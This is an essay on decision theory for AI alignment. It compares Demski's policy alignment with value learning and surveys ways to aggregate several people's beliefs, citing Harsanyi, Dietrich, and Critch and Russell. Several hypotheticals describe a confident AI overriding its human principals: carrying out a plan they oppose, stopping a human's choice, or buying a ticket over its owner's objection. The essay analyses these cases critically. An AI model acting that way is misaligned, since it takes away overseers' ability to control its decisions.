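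The essay's imaginary critic would use exactly our own prior, because a broader one would favour worlds we don't believe in. An agent whose prior contained more knowledge than ours, like the robot that already had the result of Omega's coin toss in its memory, might refuse bargains we would want it to accept.

However, nobody can write down the human prior. It may also be a poor one, and different people have different priors.

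### Scoring an AI's policy by human beliefs

Demski had worked out a version of this proposal in 2018, in *Policy Alignment*. Suppose a robot in a state of knowledge e has to choose an action, and wants to help a perfectly rational human. The human would like it to

choose the action a that maximises Σ P_H(s | the robot does a in state e) × U_H(s), summed over all possible worlds s

where P_H and U_H are the human's probabilities and utilities. Demski calls any attempt to approximate this rule policy alignment. In the more familiar approach, value learning, the robot learns U_H but replaces P_H with its own probabilities, P_R.

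The human's probabilities in the formula depend on what the robot would do in state e, but not on the robot's evidence. The rule therefore resembles the updateless one. A policy-aligned robot avoids conflicts with the human by choosing from the human's standpoint, just as an updateless agent avoids conflicts with its earlier self by choosing from that self's standpoint.

In Demski's main example, an AI starts with a database of theorems that includes the first million digits of pi, while the human knows at most a hundred. Suppose Omega plays its usual game with the 500,000th digit, which is odd. Under the human's beliefs, paying is worth $450 in expectation. A policy-aligned AI pays, but a value-learning AI refuses, even if it is updateless, because its prior already contains the digit. If Omega approached the human instead, a value-learning AI might try to stop the human from taking part.

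One commenter thought the AI should stop the human, since it knows the human will lose money. Demski conceded that his example would not persuade anyone who rejects paying Omega in general, and offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the contents, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take everything. The AI's database includes a short proof of what Omega did. A value-learning AI therefore sees no reason to leave money behind, takes everything, and gets $10. A human who trusts Omega's predictions but doesn't have the proof would value taking half at $500.

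The commenter replied that a proof of what Omega did would also settle what the AI does, leaving it nothing to decide. Demski answered that the AI might not recognise this, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. Designers could remove the proof from the AI's prior, but if they removed too much, the AI would no longer understand the consequences of its policies. He suggested that the human prior has the right level of ignorance and hoped, very speculatively, that using it would avoid the need to design a mathematically ignorant prior.

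But how much someone knows about pi depends partly on chance. An AI working for a person who had looked up the 500,000th digit would refuse to pay Omega, while one working for a neighbour who hadn't would pay.

### Why choices don't reveal beliefs

A value-learning AI keeps people's utilities but replaces their probabilities, so it has to separate what they want from what they believe. It can't do this from their choices alone. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker showed that one can change an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of its decisions. Demski calls this change Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

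In a simple case, two people bet on the weather:

| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of a dollar if it rains | 1 | 0.25 |
| Value of a dollar if it stays dry | 1 | 1 |
| Chance × value, if it rains | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance × value, if it stays dry | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Dan thinks rain is more likely than the other person does, but he cares less about what happens if it rains. Both value a dollar paid if it rains exactly as much as a dollar paid if it stays dry, so they accept the same bets.

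Suppose an AI gives rain a 30 per cent chance and can make a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $0.30 if it stays dry. Carol and Dan would each accept. By the AI's beliefs, the bet is worth 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 with Carol's utilities and 0.075 − 0.21 = −0.135 with Dan's. A value-learning AI therefore has to know whether its user's utilities are like Carol's or Dan's, while a policy-aligned AI needs only the products of probability and utility, which the user's choices reveal.

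A commenter on *Policy Alignment* suggested that probabilities and utilities differ because only probabilities change with new information. That is true of ideal agents, but we can't tell an agent's probabilities from its utilities by watching it learn. Suppose Carol and Dan hear a forecast that is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. The probability Carol assigns to rain rises to 2/3 and Dan's rises to 8/9, but both now treat a dollar in the rain as worth two dollars in dry weather, so they still make the same choices.

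An observer could separate a person's beliefs from their values by assuming that money is worth the same to them in any weather. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does not make this assumption. In its model, an assistant watches a person choose between acts and learns a score for each act as a whole. In one example with 30 choices, the learned scores differ from the person's hidden scores but lead to the same preferences. Such an assistant does not need to divide a score into a belief and a value.

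### Should the AI use what it knows?

The main objection to policy alignment is that people want help from an AI partly because it knows more than they do. A commenter gave the example of an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how it knows them. It should presumably buy the ticket, even if its owner would object.

Demski answered that the owner's beliefs include beliefs about the AI. If the owner thinks the AI is reliable about lotteries, the owner's own probabilities favor a policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is sure of the numbers, so a policy-aligned AI buys. The owner doesn't have to trust the AI very much. If a ticket costs $2 and wins $1 million, the owner should approve as long as they think the AI has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right when it is sure. An owner who trusts the AI less than that has no reason to want it to buy.

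Another of Demski's cases has higher stakes and involves no other branches. An AI has a plan that its evidence strongly supports, but humans expect the plan to turn out badly, and there is no time to find out who is right. Suppose success is worth 10 and failure −10. The AI gives success a 90 per cent chance, so the plan's expected value is 8 under its beliefs. The humans give success only a 20 per cent chance, even after hearing the AI's opinion, so the expected value is −6 under their beliefs. The value-learning AI carries out the plan, but the policy-aligned AI doesn't.

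Demski thinks the policy-aligned AI does the right thing. He admits that a value-learning AI might have arranged safeguards earlier, since people want a say in big decisions about their future. If the AI is right about the plan, the humans lose something by being cautious. But they can't check whether it is right, and a value-learning AI can overrule them whenever it is confident enough. A policy-aligned AI can think its plan is good and still defer because it believes people would want it to, although nothing guarantees that it will believe this.

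*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses how far a person should trust an AI's beliefs. If the AI shares her values, she should be willing to let it make any decision whatsoever if and only if she "totally trusts" it. Total trust means that whenever she learns the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, she comes to expect it to be at least t too. Few people will trust an AI that much, but someone who doesn't can still let it make particular kinds of decision.

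In one of the paper's examples, a woman will be offered a bet that costs x and returns 1 if it rains. She gives rain a chance of one half. She knows that the AI's probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is certain that it will rain if that probability is 0.6 and stay dry if it is 0.4. Whatever x is, she does at least as well by letting the AI choose as by choosing herself. But if x is 0.9, the AI refuses the bet even when its probability is 0.6, although by her beliefs the bet is then certain to win.

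A policy-aligned AI would do better according to her beliefs. It would treat its own probability of 0.6 as evidence, interpret that evidence as she would, and accept the bet at 0.9. So it can use its knowledge without relying on its own judgement of what that knowledge shows. But if she is wrong that the AI is too cautious, the AI will repeat her mistake.

This approach works less well when people can't understand the AI's options. Suppose an AI has a planning program that a manager trusts. The manager gives any one schedule almost no chance of being the best, but would approve a policy of reporting whichever schedule the program finds. A commenter asked why the AI could not then justify anything by adopting a policy of "do the right thing". Demski believed he could prove that the AI would behave as intended, but did not give the proof there. He acknowledged that an AI would have to compare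 fairly short descriptions of policies, and that people might not understand what a program does even if its description is short.

Another commenter suggested a compromise for engineers who had to decide now. The AI would maximise human utility according to its own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever this led to a choice very different from the one people would approve. This seems sensible for most decisions, but the AI needs enough time to ask, and the compromise doesn't settle whose beliefs it should use once it has heard the answer.

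### Are human beliefs worth keeping?

Human beliefs are often wrong, but Demski argues that an updateless agent with a permanent human prior would still usually behave as if it had updated. If people could eventually learn almost anything from enough evidence, an AI with their prior could too, and much faster. It could also use the conclusions of any algorithm that people trust more than themselves. This argument doesn't cover cross-branch stakes, so if humans give Lizard World too much weight, their AI will still make sacrifices for the lizards.

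People's beliefs are probably also inconsistent, so there may be no single function P_H to find. Demski accepts that an AI would have to decide which parts of someone's beliefs are mistakes and which to keep. Value learning faces the same problem with people's desires. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong has shown that one can attribute any values to a person by assuming the right kind of irrationality. Policy alignment removes the need to separate beliefs from values, but an AI would still have to separate both from errors.

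Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the answer depends mainly on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, Dai would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to work out the correct prior. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, he thought the AI should perhaps use that person's prior. Dai was unsure which prior to hold himself, so he did not want an AI to adopt his uncritically.

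Demski replied that someone this unsure should expect philosophical arguments to change their mind. An AI that used their prior would take this into account and might put a lot of effort into finding such arguments. But he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, and he did not fully accept that theory. He doubted that a person should consider their present beliefs worth locking in forever.

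### When the AI doesn't know our prior

In the thought experiment, the critic proposes that the AI study people and estimate their prior. The AI must then decide how to act while its estimate is uncertain. Suppose an optimistic prior and a pessimistic one each have a 50% chance of being ours. A plan is worth +10 under the optimistic prior and −8 under the pessimistic one.

The AI might take an even mixture of the candidates as its evaluation prior. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, so the AI adopts it. It would still adopt the plan after discovering that our prior is the pessimistic one, because the candidates in the mixture are rival views about how the plan will turn out, and a discovery about human psychology needn't favour either.

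Alternatively, the AI could score its policies by whichever prior turns out to be ours:

| Policy | Score by the fixed mixture | Average score by our prior |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the plan | +1 | +1 |
| Adopt it only if our prior is optimistic | +0.5 | +5 |
| Never adopt it | 0 | 0 |

An AI that uses the fixed mixture always adopts the plan, so it has no reason to find out which prior is ours. An AI that uses our prior finds out first and adopts the plan only if our prior is optimistic. This policy is worth 0.5 × 10 = +5 on average, which is 4 more than always adopting the plan, so the AI would give up as much as 4 for the information. If the AI identifies the wrong prior with probability r, the policy is worth 5 − 9r, which is still better than always adopting the plan as long as r is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

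The critic agrees that the AI should update on which prior is ours, because otherwise it might cause what we would regard as a catastrophe. Demski points out that people are in the same position as the AI, since we don't know exactly what our prior is either. By the same reasoning, we should revise our evaluation prior as we learn more about what our prior is.

He then questions whether "our prior" is the right thing to look for. He suggests that we are unsure which beliefs we endorse as a standard for making decisions, and that these may differ from the beliefs that best describe our behaviour. If an AI found that people had always given Lizard World a weight of 0.001 out of carelessness, it would keep that weight if it was looking for the prior we have, but might correct it if it was looking for the one we would endorse. However, a correction that people don't yet accept could cause the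 kind of disagreement that policy alignment was meant to prevent.

### Combining several people's beliefs

Most AI systems will affect or serve more than one person. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the more people an AI is supposed to serve, the less their preferences have in common, so alignment has to involve negotiation. The paper is about conflicting values, but people who want the same things may also disagree about how to get them.

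The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's members all have the same beliefs, and the group always respects their unanimous preferences, which economists call the Pareto principle, then it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Groups whose members have different beliefs are harder to handle. Suppose such a group combines its members' probabilities into a group prior and, separately, their utilities into a group utility function. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, showed that if the group also accepts any belief that all its members share and always satisfies the Pareto principle, then one member's beliefs must determine the group's.

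Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995) reached a similar result for groups whose preferences, like their members', follow expected utility theory. A weak version of the Pareto principle leads to a form of dictatorship, and a stronger version generally leaves no solution. Exceptions occur when the members' beliefs or utilities are identical or related in special ways.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example of how the conflict arises. Two gentlemen are considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each believes he has an 85 per cent chance of winning. Both prefer to fight, because each expects a utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. But if the group gives their utilities equal weight, the duel is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 to the group whoever wins, so no group belief about the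 winner can make it worthwhile.

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the Pareto principle is too strong here. The men agree only because their different beliefs cancel out their different desires, and this "spurious unanimity" is a poor reason for society to approve of the duel. They therefore apply the principle only to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. The group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities.

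Even this restricted principle has a difficulty, which *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls complementary ignorance: people may agree about a probability only because each lacks what the others know. Suppose a prize is in the left-hand box if two coins match, and otherwise in the right-hand box. One person has seen only the first coin and another only the second. Both give the left-hand box a chance of one half, but together they could work out where the prize is. An earlier version of the paper, *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), argues that choosing collective beliefs is a problem about knowledge and choosing a measure of social welfare is one about ethics, and that one theorem need not settle both.

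If an AI averages people's beliefs, the timing of the averaging also matters. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows this with another duel. The first man gives a probability of 0.85 that he is stronger, 0.05 that the second man is stronger, and 0.10 that the second man has a better weapon. The second man's probabilities for the same three possibilities are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The second man is reckless and values losing at 0, so the group values a win for the first man at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. Both men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon.

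| How the group forms its beliefs | Chance that the first man wins | Value of the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average the old beliefs, then update | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| Update each man's beliefs, then average | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Use geometric averages, in either order | 0.80 | +0.01 |

A geometric average of two probabilities is the square root of their product, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Dietrich proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a group can update consistently only if it combines beliefs geometrically and values by a weighted sum. An AI that used geometric averages would not have to decide whether to combine people's beliefs before or after they saw shared evidence.

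How people's priors are averaged can decide whether an updateless AI makes sacrifices for the lizards. Suppose one person gives Lizard World a weight of 0.001 and another gives it one in a billion. The ordinary average is about 0.0005, which is above the break-even weight of one in 10,000, so the AI gives up $100. The geometric average is about one in a million, so it refuses. But geometric averages would also give little weight to a danger that only one person had recognised, and anyone who gave a possibility a probability of zero would remove it from the group's prior.

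### Letting the principals bet

An AI can also serve several people without giving them a common prior. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a robot that will divide a cake between its principals, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

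Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. Critch and Russell prove that a robot can't achieve this by updating on the colour and then maximising a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. With roughly equal weights, for example, it would always split the cake.

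They show that a policy is Pareto optimal, so that neither principal can gain without the other losing, if and only if at each step the robot maximises

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B]

for some starting weights w_A and w_B. Here o is everything the robot has observed, P_A(o) is the probability that Alice's prior gave to those observations, and E_A[U_A] is her expected utility by her own updated beliefs. The terms for Bob have the same meaning. The robot therefore judges what is good for each principal by that person's beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever predicted its observations better. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and splitting it scores 20. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their weights would never change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

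The result assumes that the robot's environment responds only to what it actually does, so it doesn't cover games like Omega's. In such games, the robot could still compare whole policies by a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob expected at the start, but it could no longer choose each action separately using the shifting weights.

Gilboa and colleagues could object that Alice and Bob's agreement is as spurious as the duellists'. Whatever the colour, one of them gets 30 and the other nothing, whereas splitting the cake would give them 40 in total, so the bet lowers their combined utility under any single set of beliefs. Critch and Russell are interested in what would persuade people to share an AI, and for that purpose it matters that both principals expect to gain, even though they can't both be right. They worry that if two countries can't agree on a policy for a joint system, each will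 rush to build its own and have less time to make it safe. The fact that both principals expect to gain is a weaker reason for an AI to act this way towards people who never agreed to the bet.

Critch and Russell also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's priors and still disagree. In practice, each might learn from the other's opinion, or misstate their own beliefs to get better terms. Alice and Bob also have to keep to the agreement after the bets are settled. Suppose the robot observes something every day for ten days to which Alice gave a 60 per cent chance and Bob 40 per cent. Her weight grows relative to his by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, so if they started equal, Bob ends with less than 2 per cent of the total weight. He accepted this possibility in advance, as an agent that commits to paying Omega does, but he now has a strong reason to want the robot replaced.
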